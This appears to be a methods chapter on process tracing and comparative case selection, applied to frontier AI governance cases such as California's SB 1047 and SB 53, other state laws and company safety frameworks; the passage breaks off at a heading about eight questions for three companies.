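# Process Tracing and Comparative Case Methods for Studying AI Governance

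## Small-n methods and the few cases of AI governance

Process tracing and comparative case methods help researchers explain events that have happened too few times for statistical analysis. In process tracing, a researcher looks within one case for evidence that favours one explanation of its outcome over another. In comparative work, the researcher looks for differences between a few cases that could account for their different outcomes. Political scientists use these methods to study revolutions and regime changes, among other subjects, and call the work "small-n", where n is the number of cases, often between one and about a dozen.

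Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are a small-n subject too. Few legislatures have passed laws on these models. Few companies have published a safety framework, which is a policy for testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. International agreements are even rarer.

### Two California bills

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. A year later he signed SB 53, another frontier-model bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Why did only the second become law?

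Several things had changed since Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 required less, mainly that companies publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The AI company Anthropic endorsed it. A group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto had published recommendations, and the US Senate had voted down an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Any of these changes, or some combination, could explain the different outcome.

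The usual statistical tool for separating such explanations is regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes on average when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Let y be 1 for a signed bill and 0 for a vetoed one, and let x₁ to x₄ stand for the four changes, each 0 for SB 1047 and 1 for SB 53. The regression is then

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

The vetoed bill gives a = 0, and the signed one gives b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ = 1. These two equations don't determine the four coefficients separately. They fit equally well if all the weight is on the weaker text, all of it is on the endorsement, or a quarter is on each factor.

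More bills would help, though by less than one might hope. King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a textbook that carries the logic of statistics over to qualitative research, give a formula for the number of observations a study needs:

n = σ² / [(1 − R²) × S² × V]

Here σ² is the variation in the outcome that the known causes leave unexplained, S² is the variation in the suspected cause, and V is the uncertainty the researcher accepts (the square of the standard error). R² measures how well the rival explanations predict the suspected cause. Suppose companies endorse half of all bills (S² = 0.25), σ² is 0.2, and the researcher accepts a standard error of 0.2, so that only an effect of at least about 40 percentage points would stand out from chance. If endorsement is unrelated to the other explanations, the study needs 20 bills. If companies mostly endorse weak bills,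 so that R² is 0.8, it needs 100. For the easiest situations, which don't include frontier AI bills, King, Keohane and Verba put the number at "probably more than five but fewer than twenty".

### Cases, observations and causes

George and Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, define a case as "an instance of a class of events", which Gerring (2007), in *Case Study Research*, thinks is probably the most common understanding. SB 1047 is a case of both a frontier AI bill and a vetoed California bill, and what we can compare it with depends on which class we choose. An observation is one piece of evidence about a case. In an example from López and Bowers (2025), *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, the French Revolution is one case within the population of revolutions, while a speech by Robespierre and the public accounts published in 1781 are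 observations about it. Observations about SB 53 would include a dated amendment, a company's letter to the governor and a line in the signing message.

Cross-case inference starts from differences between cases, such as endorsed bills passing more often than others. Within-case inference starts from observations about a single case, such as an email in which a governor's aide says that the endorsement has settled the matter. Most good studies use both, but neither avoids a difficulty inherent in the idea of a cause.

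To say that Anthropic's endorsement caused the signing is to say that Newsom would not have signed without it if everything else up to that moment had been the same. This is the counterfactual definition of a cause. If y(1) is the outcome with the cause and y(0) is the outcome without it, the effect is y(1) − y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, which the statistician Paul Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. In López and Bowers's example, knowing the effect of publishing the accounts would require a second France in which nobody published them. Whatever followed from the cause must be free to change in the imagined case. If the endorsement led other companies to drop their opposition, that is part of its effect, and holding their position fixed would leave that part out.

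López and Bowers stress that a larger n does not remove the problem. Studying a thousand bills would let researchers estimate the average effect of an endorsement, but it would not show what would have happened to SB 53 without its endorsement.

Knowing the average effect of company endorsements doesn't settle whether an endorsement caused a particular bill to pass. Suppose that companies endorse bills at random, and that 60% of endorsed bills pass compared with 40% of the others. The average effect is then 20 percentage points. If an endorsement never causes a bill to fail, about 40 of every 60 endorsed bills that pass would have passed anyway, and the endorsement made the difference for the other 20. So even with a perfect estimate of the average effect, the odds are two to one against the endorsement having made the difference for a particular bill that passed, and only evidence about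 that bill can change those odds.

Researchers look for that evidence along the causal mechanism, the chain of actors and actions through which a cause produces an outcome. If the endorsement mattered, they would expect the company to have told the bill's drafters what it could accept, the governor's office to have learned of its position before deciding, and somebody there to have treated it as a reason for the decision. Each step would have involved particular people at a particular time, and may have left a trace. Under the rival explanation, that the expert group's recommendations were decisive, researchers would expect different traces, such as the drafters rewriting the bill after reading the recommendations, whatever the company thought.

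### From Mill to George

Comparative case methods are older than process tracing. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill described the "method of difference", which compares a case where something occurs with an otherwise similar case where it does not. The one circumstance that differs is the cause or part of it. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, quotes Mill as calling the method's use in politics "completely out of the question", because no two societies are similar enough.

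Lijphart found that standard too exacting. His article, which set the terms for small-n work for decades, described the problem as "many variables, small number of cases". He proposed adding cases, merging variables that express the same underlying thing, choosing cases alike in most respects, and restricting the analysis to the variables that matter most. One way to get similar cases is to compare a single country with itself at two dates. The two California bills allow a similar comparison, since they share a state, governor and sponsor and are one year apart. But Lijphart warned that "the same country is not really the same at different times", and the four changes listed above illustrate this.

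Lijphart also warned against rejecting a hypothesis because of one contrary case, and admitted having done so in an earlier article. That article had attacked a theory linking many-party systems to instability by pointing to the Netherlands, which had six parties and was stable between the wars. A few exceptions don't refute a claim about what usually happens, but in a study of eight AI bills, a single exception looks far more damaging than it is.

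Even so, Lijphart ranked the comparative method below statistics and advised using statistics wherever possible. Single cases ranked lower still. Collier (1993), in *The Comparative Method*, recounts that the psychologist Donald Campbell co-wrote in 1963 that one-shot case studies were "of almost no scientific value", but reversed that view in 1975. Campbell now argued that any hypothesis about a case has implications for many facets of it, so a researcher can check the hypothesis repeatedly within the case. Meanwhile, the political scientist Alexander George was working to make comparisons more systematic. In 1979 George set out structured, focused comparison, in which the researcher asks the same theory-based questions of every case and looks only at the aspects those questions cover. George went on to develop process tracing to complement it within cases.

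### One case, many observations

The dispute over single cases sharpened in 1994, when King, Keohane and Verba argued that one observation, by which they meant one measurement of the outcome on one unit, cannot test a causal claim. They gave three reasons. An outcome nearly always has more than one possible explanation, and a single observation cannot separate them. The measurement may be wrong. Chance also affects social outcomes, so a true theory will sometimes mispredict. Their main advice was therefore to increase the number of observations by adding units, by looking at parts of a unit or at the same unit over time, or by measuring other things the theory predicts.

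The advice to look for more observations within each case is practical in AI governance. A bill's enactment counts once, but the bill also goes through committee votes, floor votes and rounds of amendment, and a theory about industry pressure predicts something about each. King, Keohane and Verba add that the process under study must take place in the new units. Studying individual US states would not help explain why Washington restricts exports of AI chips, because states do not make that decision, but studying their representatives' votes on export bills might.

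Many case-study researchers objected that this turned their work into statistics with too little data. *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright 2006) defends a distinction between two kinds of evidence. A data-set observation is a row in a table, containing all the scores for one case. A causal-process observation is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that is not part of such a table. The aide's email about the endorsement is a causal-process observation. It does not raise n from 8 to 9, and its value depends on how hard it would be to explain if the endorsement had been irrelevant. The standard reply to the objection about many variables and few cases is therefore that a single case can yield many telling observations, and a few of them may rule out rival explanations that no comparison of eight bills could.

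The two camps agree on more than their debate suggests. King, Keohane and Verba say that most case studies contain many observable implications and so escape their criticism of studies with a single observation. Collier grants the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's point that comparisons across a handful of cases are, on their own, a weak basis for causal claims, and he uses evidence from within the cases to strengthen them. The camps still disagree about whether such evidence is the same kind that data sets contain, and subject to the same rules, or needs rules of its own.

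As Brady and colleagues report it, the political methodologist Nathaniel Beck objects that causal-process observations may help explain singular events but do little to support general claims, which he takes to be the business of social science. Beck (2010), in *Causal Process "Observation"*, adds that nobody can meaningfully combine them with a quantitative data set, and that the sound part of the advice to use them is ordinary good research design. Brady and colleagues answer with examples from astronomy, paleontology and epidemiology, where scientists have used such evidence to help draw general conclusions. These examples answer the claim that it can't be done, but they don't show that any given case study has done it. Brady and colleagues also accept a milder warning from another critic, Phillips Shively, that what a researcher finds inside a case picked for its unusual outcome may be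 true only of that case. For example, even an excellent account of why Newsom signed SB 53 may be of little use for understanding the next governor's decisions.

The reply has other weaknesses. The number of observations matters much less than their independence. Ten newspaper stories that rest on one leak count as one observation, and a fifth interview with the same lobbying coalition adds little to the fourth. Even a vivid observation adds nothing if it fits every explanation equally well. Researchers also tend to find the evidence their favoured theory predicts, and they cannot test a rival explanation that nobody thought of. No document shows the counterfactual directly. Even if Newsom praised the expert group in his signing message, he might have already decided and wanted a respectable reason.

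Two developments since the 1990s have strengthened the reply. Philosophers of science, including Wesley Salmon, came to hold that statistical association explains nothing by itself and is only evidence of underlying mechanisms, which made tracing a mechanism in one case a respectable form of explanation. Methodologists also began to use probabilities, rather than informal labels such as "smoking gun", to express how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. They usually do this with Bayesian methods, which update an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in.

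López and Bowers offer an alternative that needs no initial belief. Suppose two interviews both favour the researcher's theory. López and Bowers imagine an urn that holds those two pieces of evidence and three unseen ones that fit the rival theory, the smallest number that puts the rival's evidence in the majority. The chance of drawing exactly the two favourable pieces is one in ten. This is a p-value, the probability of finding evidence this favourable if the rival were true. The model assumes that every piece is equally easy to find, which is rarely so when the researcher chooses whom to interview. They therefore add a test of how much a biased search would change the result. The p-value is still only as good as the judgment about which interviews count against the rival.

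### Recent, unfinished, copied and partly secret

Most participants in AI governance are still in their jobs and have reasons to tell the story in a certain way. The papers that might contradict them are not yet in archives like those that scholars of the French Revolution have had for two centuries. A researcher working a year after an event often depends on press reports and public letters, whose writers were trying to influence the outcome.

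The cases also keep changing. A bill counted as a failure in 2024 can return in another form and pass in 2025. Companies revise their safety frameworks, and legislators amend laws before the main duties take effect. Researchers therefore need to date the outcome they are explaining, and they may need to revise the explanation when the outcome changes.

Copying reduces the number of independent cases. Legislators borrow from one another's bills, and a company writing its first safety framework can read those of its competitors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. When a trait spreads from one society to others, each society that has it can look like a separate confirmation of a theory, although the cases share one origin. Lijphart mentions it as a problem that statistical controls do not solve. A formula from survey statistics shows roughly how much information is lost. If n observations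 all correlate with one another to degree r, they carry as much information about an average as n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. Twelve bills with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two, independent bills. King, Keohane and Verba advise researchers facing such dependence to claim less certainty and then to study the dependence itself, since it often points to a cause they have left out. Here the copying may be the most interesting finding, because if a state passes a bill because another state passed it first, a theory about local industry pressure has missed the main cause.

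Secrecy makes missing evidence hard to interpret. Much of what would settle a question about a safety framework, such as a board discussion or a draft that the lawyers cut, stays inside the company. If a complete archive contains no trace of a meeting, the meeting probably did not take place, but the lack of a public trace that a company weakened its framework under commercial pressure is little evidence that it didn't, because there would be no public trace either way. Leakers, litigants and press offices select what does become public, and each has a view of what the story should be.

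## Defining the outcome, listing the cases and choosing among them

A researcher has to define the outcome before collecting cases, because each outcome has its own set of cases and its own kind of failure. In AI governance, people use "regulation" for several different outcomes, though most often they mean that a jurisdiction has rules of some kind. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, so the bill is a case of adoption. Its duties began in January 2026, and whether each large developer meets them is a matter of compliance. If developers now test or release models differently than they would have without the law, the law has affected their conduct.

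| Outcome | One case is | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | a jurisdiction in a given period | a jurisdiction without such rules |
| Adoption | a bill, or a company that could publish a framework | a bill that dies, or a company that publishes nothing |
| Compliance | a developer under a duty already in force | a developer that breaks the duty |
| Effect on conduct | a decision that the rule could have changed | a decision that would have gone the same way anyway |

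The number of cases depends on the outcome being studied. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a study of adoption by US states has three cases of adoption. But the New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027, so a study of compliance has only California's SB 53 to examine until then. Evidence on compliance with SB 53 is also still early. A year after it passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still discussed its implementation as a set of choices for California to make.

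Compliance with a law is also weak evidence that the law had an effect. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). SB 53's duty to publish one began the next month, and a company on the list could comply mostly by updating a document it already had. A bill can also affect what companies do without becoming law. If a company wrote its framework in the summer of 2024 because it expected SB 1047 to become law, the bill had an effect even though Newsom vetoed it.

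Treating adoption as a yes-or-no outcome can hide industry's influence on what a law requires. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it became law. A theory that industry blocks regulation fails on SB 53 if the outcome is whether California passed a frontier AI law, but does fairly well if the outcome is how much the law requires.

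The breadth of the definition matters as much. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) describes bills from a single legislative session on chatbots, advertising, healthcare and employment, among other subjects. One of them, SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. Under a broad definition of AI regulation, that session alone supplies more cases than all the frontier AI laws in the country. But SB 947 puts duties on employers, and a theory about fear of catastrophic harm makes no predictions about it. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori called this problem conceptual stretching, which Collier explains as extending a concept to cases that some of its meaning doesn't fit. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, suggest asking "what are we trying to explain,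 and what is this a case of?"

### The cases as of December 2026

Suppose the population is every text that sets rules or commitments for developers of frontier AI, or would have changed those rules or commitments. The starting list below gives only dates and status.

| Group | Case | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding laws | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2024 | Duties in force since August 2025 |
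| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| | California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| | New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| | Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Failed bills | California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Governor's veto |
| | Federal moratorium on state AI laws | July 2025 | Senate struck it from a budget bill |
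| Company safety frameworks | Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 2.2 in December 2025 |
| | OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 in December 2025 |
| | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Version 3.0 in December 2025 |
| | Naver, Magic | mid-2024 | Public |
| | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | 2025 | Public |
| International texts and talks | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 | Voluntary |
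| | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Nonbinding |
| | US–China government talks on AI | May 2024 | First round in Geneva, no joint text |
| | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary; 16 companies, later 20 |
| | Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Opened for signature; binds states that ratify |
| | Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Nonbinding; US and UK did not sign |

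The framework rows stop in December 2025, when METR made its count. Stopping there also makes sense because California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026. A framework that first appeared in 2026 may therefore reflect compliance as much as voluntary adoption, and a study of why companies volunteer should keep the two periods separate.

Other limits on the set of cases need reasons too. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind the companies that build the country's strongest models, but they cover public AI services generally and mainly regulate content. A researcher can include or exclude them, as long as the reason comes from the theory. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, states her reasons for each exclusion. To test a claim about economic growth in developing countries, she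 starts with every developing country in the World Bank's data, plus Taiwan. She then removes countries with Communist governments, because the theory concerns capitalist and mixed economies. She also removes high-income oil exporters, countries at civil war for more than a third of the period and those with under a million people, because those features affect growth in ways unrelated to the theory. A critic can dispute any of these exclusions and rerun the test.

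Such openness is possible only if the researcher can list the population, which Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, calls a "big assumption" for subjects like protests and new political parties. In AI governance, whether this is possible depends on the kind of case. Legislatures number their bills, so searching legislative databases with fixed terms and a recorded date can recover even those that died in committee without a vote. The list above has only two failed bills because it was drawn from well-known cases. Frameworks are harder to list, since someone must decide which company documents count. Failed talks between governments may leave no public trace, so nobody knows how many belong in the table.

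### Laws, provisions, versions and company-years

The number of cases also depends on the unit of analysis. The three state laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a study of provisions has at least nine cases. The twelve frameworks count as at least eighteen cases if each version is separate, because by December 2025 Anthropic had issued four versions, Google DeepMind three and OpenAI two.

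| Unit | Number | How the count works |
|---|---|---|
| State law | 3 | California, New York, Illinois |
| Provision | 9 | 3 laws × 3 subjects |
| Framework | 12 | one per company |
| Framework version | 18 or more | 4 + 3 + 2, and at least one for each of the other nine companies |
| Company-year | 60 | 20 Seoul signatories × 3 years, 2023 to 2025 |

A company-year is one company in one calendar year. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, two had a framework at the end of 2023, five at the end of 2024 and twelve at the end of 2025. That makes 19 company-years with a framework and 41 without.

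The right unit of analysis is one across which both the cause and the outcome vary. A study of why companies loosen their rules needs to compare versions of those rules, because only a change from one version to the next can show loosening. A study of when companies first publish their rules can use company-years, dropping each company from the data once it has published. Company-years help much less if the suspected cause is national law. Every company in a country then has the same value for the cause in a given year, so sixty company-years can amount to a handful of countries.

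### Why copied provisions add little

The state laws clearly illustrate Galton's problem, in which cases with a shared origin are mistaken for independent confirmations. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows the model of bills in California and New York. All three contain a clause that allows a developer to follow a federal standard in place of a state requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. After a state agency designates a federal standard at least as strict as the state's, the developer can choose it by filing a declaration. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting the state's, and breaking it violates state law.

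Three legislatures could have arrived at this clause separately because they faced the same problem. Congress had passed no comprehensive framework and might later pass one that overrode their laws, and Pritzker complained on signing that Congress and the president were unwilling to act. Shared mechanics, such as the filed declaration, are better evidence of copying than the shared purpose, because a drafter could have achieved that purpose without them. Shared arbitrary numbers are better evidence still. The California and New York laws both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and nothing about AI risk makes that threshold more natural than $400 million.

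The direction of copying is harder to establish. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's passed SB 53, but California's governor signed first. New York then amended its law in 2026. Either state could be the model, depending on whether a researcher goes by the date of passage or of signing. The researcher would have to compare dated drafts, provision by provision.

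Whichever direction the copying went, it limits how much information the extra units add. For correlated observations, the effective number of independent cases is n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of units and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.6, three laws carry as much information as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent cases. Splitting them into nine provisions raises this only to 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is 1.67 here, so further splitting would never yield even two independent cases. The value of r is an assumption, and provisions in the same law are probably more alike than provisions in different laws, but any correlation well above zero limits the number of independent cases in the same way.

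The differences between a copy and its model are still informative. The clause covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers the safety framework and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. Local politics may explain why Illinois went further, even if it can't explain why the state has the clause. The companies' frameworks need similar care. Seven of the twelve companies first published theirs in 2025. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish by the Paris summit that February, so a shared deadline may explain the timing as much as anything inside each company.

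### Failures that could have succeeded

Most cases where an outcome didn't occur are useless as comparisons. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, point out that the United States in 1900 had no social revolution, yet Theda Skocpol never considered it in her study of revolutions. Their principle is to choose negative cases only where the outcome was possible. To apply it, a researcher lists the causes in the theory, keeps the cases where at least one of them was clearly present, and drops any case with a feature that rules the outcome out.

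Suppose the outcome is a US state enacting a frontier AI law. Forty-seven states have not, but a theory about how governors weigh industry pressure against public concern doesn't apply to a state where nobody introduced a bill. The useful negative cases are introduced bills that died. SB 1047, which passed both chambers before the veto, came about as close to enactment as a failed bill can. If the question is instead why legislators introduce such bills, the states without one become the relevant negative cases, and requiring a bill would exclude them. For company frameworks, the eight Seoul signatories missing from METR's list are natural negative cases, since each had promised to publish one.

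Deciding whether the outcome was possible in a case takes judgment when causes vary by degree. *Appendix F* to a study of state intervention in foreign takeovers describes one attempt. The suspected causes were economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, and the researcher tried the median of each as the threshold, then the average. Either way, only a negligible number of cases dropped out, probably because the study had already limited its population by sector and size. The researcher then drew four negative cases at random from those where the causes were strongest. According to the appendix, any threshold is subjective, and leaving irrelevant cases in does little harm because they can only make a real relationship look weaker.

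That last claim does not hold in general. Suppose ten states have frontier bills. In five, a leading developer endorses the bill, and three of the bills pass. In the other five, no leading developer endorses the bill, and one passes. The pass rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points. Adding the forty states that had neither a bill nor an endorsement lowers the rate without endorsement to 1 in 45, about 2%, and widens the gap to 58 points, although those states provide no information about the effect of endorsements.

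Researchers can also learn from studying negative cases individually. *Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen 2017) argues that these cases can show how a possible outcome failed to occur, and whether the mechanism thought to have produced the successes also operated in the failures. If it did, the researcher has to reject or refine the proposed mechanism. For example, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he vetoed the bill. Anyone who attributes the signing of SB 53 to Anthropic's endorsement therefore has to explain why its guarded support for SB 1047 was not enough.

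### Choosing a few cases from the list

A researcher with only five laws or twelve frameworks to study may be able to trace them all. This takes longer, but it avoids having to justify choosing some cases over others. When tracing every case is too much work, choosing a few at random is a poor substitute, because random samples are representative on average but a single small one can be far off. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population with values between 0 and 1 and a true average of 0.5. With a thousand cases per sample, the sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009. With five cases it was 0.128, so an average below 0.37 or above 0.63 would not be unusual.

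Their alternative is to choose a case by how it compares with the rest. The article sets out seven strategies: typical, diverse, extreme, deviant, influential, most-similar and most-different. Most-likely and least-likely cases come instead from an older literature on "crucial" cases, and Levy includes them among his research designs in *Case Studies*. The table gives a candidate case for each of the six strategies readers will meet most often.

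| Strategy | Question it answers | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Where the theory fits, how did the cause produce the outcome? | Microsoft, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published in 2025 |
| Deviant | What has the theory left out? | Mistral AI, which signed but is not on METR's list |
| Most-likely | Does the theory fail even where everything favours it? | Anthropic, for the theory that frameworks restrain releases |
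| Least-likely | Does the theory hold even where everything is against it? | California, for the theory that public concern can outweigh industry |
| Most-similar | What differs between two cases that are otherwise alike? | SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Most-different | What do two otherwise unlike cases with the same outcome share? | Amazon and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, which both signed and published |

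A case is typical or deviant only relative to a stated theory, which here is that companies that publicly promise to publish a framework will do so. Seawright and Gerring give the example of predicting how democratic a country is from its wealth. Singapore is deviant there because it is far less democratic than its income suggests. A better theory might make it typical, just as Mistral would become typical if the researcher found, say, that signatories whose customers don't ask about safety tend not to publish. But a researcher who found that explanation by studying Mistral can't use the same evidence to confirm it. Seawright and Gerring recommend admitting that the work was exploratory, adding cases suited to a test, or playing down the parts that no longer bear on the hypothesis.

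A most-likely case is most informative when the theory fails, and a least-likely case when it succeeds. Anthropic is a most-likely case for the theory that safety frameworks constrain companies, because it published the first framework and has made safety central to its public identity. If its framework did hold back a release, few would be surprised, and the finding would tell us little about other companies. If the framework never constrained a decision when the company was under pressure, that would cast doubt on the theory for every company. California is a least-likely case for the theory that public concern can produce a frontier law, because most of the leading US developers are based there. If public concern could produce such a law in California, it should be able to do so in states with less to lose.

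The weakness of this approach is that researchers must judge which outcomes are likely. A researcher who thinks that legislative expertise and an appetite for technology law drive regulation would call California the state most likely to regulate, and the bills that Tobey and colleagues list support that view. The political scientist Steffen Hertog calls the grounds for choosing cases in the older literature "relatively hazy" and gives such judgments as his example. Researchers can address this by stating, before they look at the outcome, which causes are strong and which are weak in the chosen case, under both the theory and its main rival.

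Most-different pairs are usually weaker evidence than most-similar ones, though they can rule out a supposed necessary cause. Amazon and G42 differ in home government, size and ownership, and both published, so publishing does not require Amazon's home government, size or ownership. A diverse set would take one case from each category, such as a law in force, a vetoed bill and a law still waiting to take effect. An extreme case has a rare value, as Illinois does with its audits. Removing an influential case would change the overall result, and among the state laws that case is probably California, because much of the rest resembles it. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested selection rules on simulated data and found that some lead to valid causal inferences much more reliably than others.

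### Choosing by the outcome

The most common way to pick cases is to take the successes and look for what they share. Geddes shows how this can mislead. Scholars of rapid growth had focused on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, seen that all five repressed or co-opted their labour unions, and concluded that repression helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the wider set of developing countries, where the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, which she tested separately in case the theory applied only to them, it accounted for 1%. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes does not claim to have refuted the theory, since a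 simple two-variable test can miss an effect that appears once other factors are held constant.

Researchers can introduce this bias without choosing successes on purpose. East Asian countries grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing cases from East Asia was nearly the same as choosing them by growth. Similarly, choosing "jurisdictions that lead on technology policy" for a study of AI laws would be nearly the same as choosing cases by outcome.

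An invented example shows how much information the failures hold. Suppose that 40 frontier bills come to a decision, that 10 pass and that companies endorsed 8 of those 10. A researcher who studies only the 10 would see a strong pattern. The 30 failures could look like either of these:

| | Passed (10) | Failed, version A (30) | Failed, version B (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies endorsed | 8 | 24 | 6 |
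| No endorsement | 2 | 6 | 24 |

The same ten bills pass in versions A and B. In version A, 8 of 32 endorsed bills pass, as do 2 of 8 others. Both rates are 25%, so endorsement makes no difference. In version B, 8 of 14 endorsed bills pass (57%), compared with 2 of 26 others (8%).

Studying only cases with a high outcome tends to make a regression underestimate the effect of a cause. In a simulated example from Collier and Mahoney, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across all cases, but by only 0.18 among the cases with a high outcome. Many of those cases scored high because of some other factor, which flattens the slope. A regression on strict AI laws alone will therefore tend to underrate the causes of strictness, whereas reading the same laws for common features will tend to overrate whatever they share. Choosing cases by the cause does not distort the slope in this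 way, provided the relationship is linear. A study of the Seoul commitments is thus more reliable if it picks companies by whether they signed than if it picks them by whether they published.

Researchers may have good reason to choose cases by outcome. If a theory says that no frontier AI law passes without a leading developer's support, a single law that passed without it refutes the theory. Failed bills can't refute it, because the theory allows bills to fail with or without support. But the theory could be false even if every law studied had support. If one law in five passes without support, the chance that five laws in a row all have it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A condition can also be necessary but trivial. Every enacted bill had a sponsor, but so did every bill that died, and a researcher learns this only by looking at the failures.

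Mikkelsen accepts that process-tracing studies of successes alone are possible and valuable. A dated email can show why Newsom signed SB 53, even without a comparison to SB 1047, which he vetoed. But it can't show how often governors veto bills when the same cause is present, and most general claims about AI laws depend on that.

A few cases in which the suspected cause is present but the outcome doesn't occur don't refute the causal claim either. Geddes used such cases against Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help bring about social revolutions. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon replies that her evidence is compelling only if a threat has to be either necessary or sufficient for a revolution. A threat without a revolution contradicts the claim that threats are sufficient. If threats only make revolutions more likely, the relevant comparison is between how often revolutions occur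 with a threat and without one. In Version B, six endorsed bills failed, but endorsed bills still passed at seven times the rate of unendorsed ones.

### Faults visible in a published study

Readers can check much of this without access to the data. They can start with the population, because many studies never state it. An article may examine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and draw a conclusion about "AI companies". If it gives no rule for listing the cases it could have included, the conclusion covers only those three. A study may also describe a broader population in its abstract than in its methods section, and a large n may turn out to be sixty company-years from twenty companies that faced the same deadline.

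A preference for famous cases is harder to notice, since everyone in a field tends to share it. The sociologist Colin Beck examined all the comparative case studies of revolution he could identify that appeared in English between 1970 and 2009. To his surprise, they clearly favoured modern revolutions, especially leftist and insurgent ones, over the great revolutions. Researchers in AI governance are likely to favour SB 1047, the EU AI Act and Anthropic's framework, all of which involved public arguments and left plenty of documents in English. Lobbying is easiest to see in public fights, so a literature built on them will probably overstate its importance. A reader can check for this preference in a few minutes by comparing a study's cases with a list that someone else compiled. If the study discusses company frameworks but leaves out Naver, G42 and Magic, the reader can ask whether its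 argument would still hold if they were included.

Leaving out cases where the outcome didn't occur is the easiest fault to spot and the most damaging to a causal claim. A study of the twelve companies with frameworks might report that all of them had a safety team before they published. But the eight other Seoul signatories may have had one too. A researcher without time for eight more case studies can still check whether each of those companies had a safety team. If six of them did, having one does little to explain which companies published.

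## Asking the same questions of every company safety framework

After choosing the cases, a researcher has to collect comparable information about each one. This is awkward with safety frameworks because companies organise them differently. Anthropic uses capability thresholds, Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, and OpenAI sorts capabilities into High and Critical. A researcher who just notes whatever seems important in each document will end up with three summaries that don't compare the frameworks.

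Alexander George developed structured, focused comparison to solve the same problem in foreign-policy research. Case studies had multiplied after the Second World War, but researchers tended to follow their own interests and use whatever records were at hand. In 1968 the political scientist James Rosenau complained that the results did not accumulate. In their textbook chapter *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, George and Bennett explain how the method prevents this by requiring common questions (structure) and a limited set of aspects (focus).

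Structure rules out questions that fit only one case. "Why did Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust accept the 2026 rewrite?" cannot be asked of Google DeepMind, which has no such trust, but "Who has to agree before the company can weaken its framework?" can be asked of any company. Structure also keeps a researcher from asking only one company about audits because its website happens to mention them.

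A focused comparison covers only the parts of each case that bear on the research question. George and Bennett point out that scholars have used the Cuban Missile Crisis to study deterrence, negotiation and the personalities of leaders, and that each subject needs different facts. Safety frameworks can also be used to study many subjects. A researcher who wants to know whether companies promise to hold back dangerous models can skip what NVIDIA writes about unlawful discrimination. George and Bennett also warn against using the method mechanically. Asking every company twenty questions copied from a compliance checklist would follow the format but test no theory.

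### Eight questions for three companies

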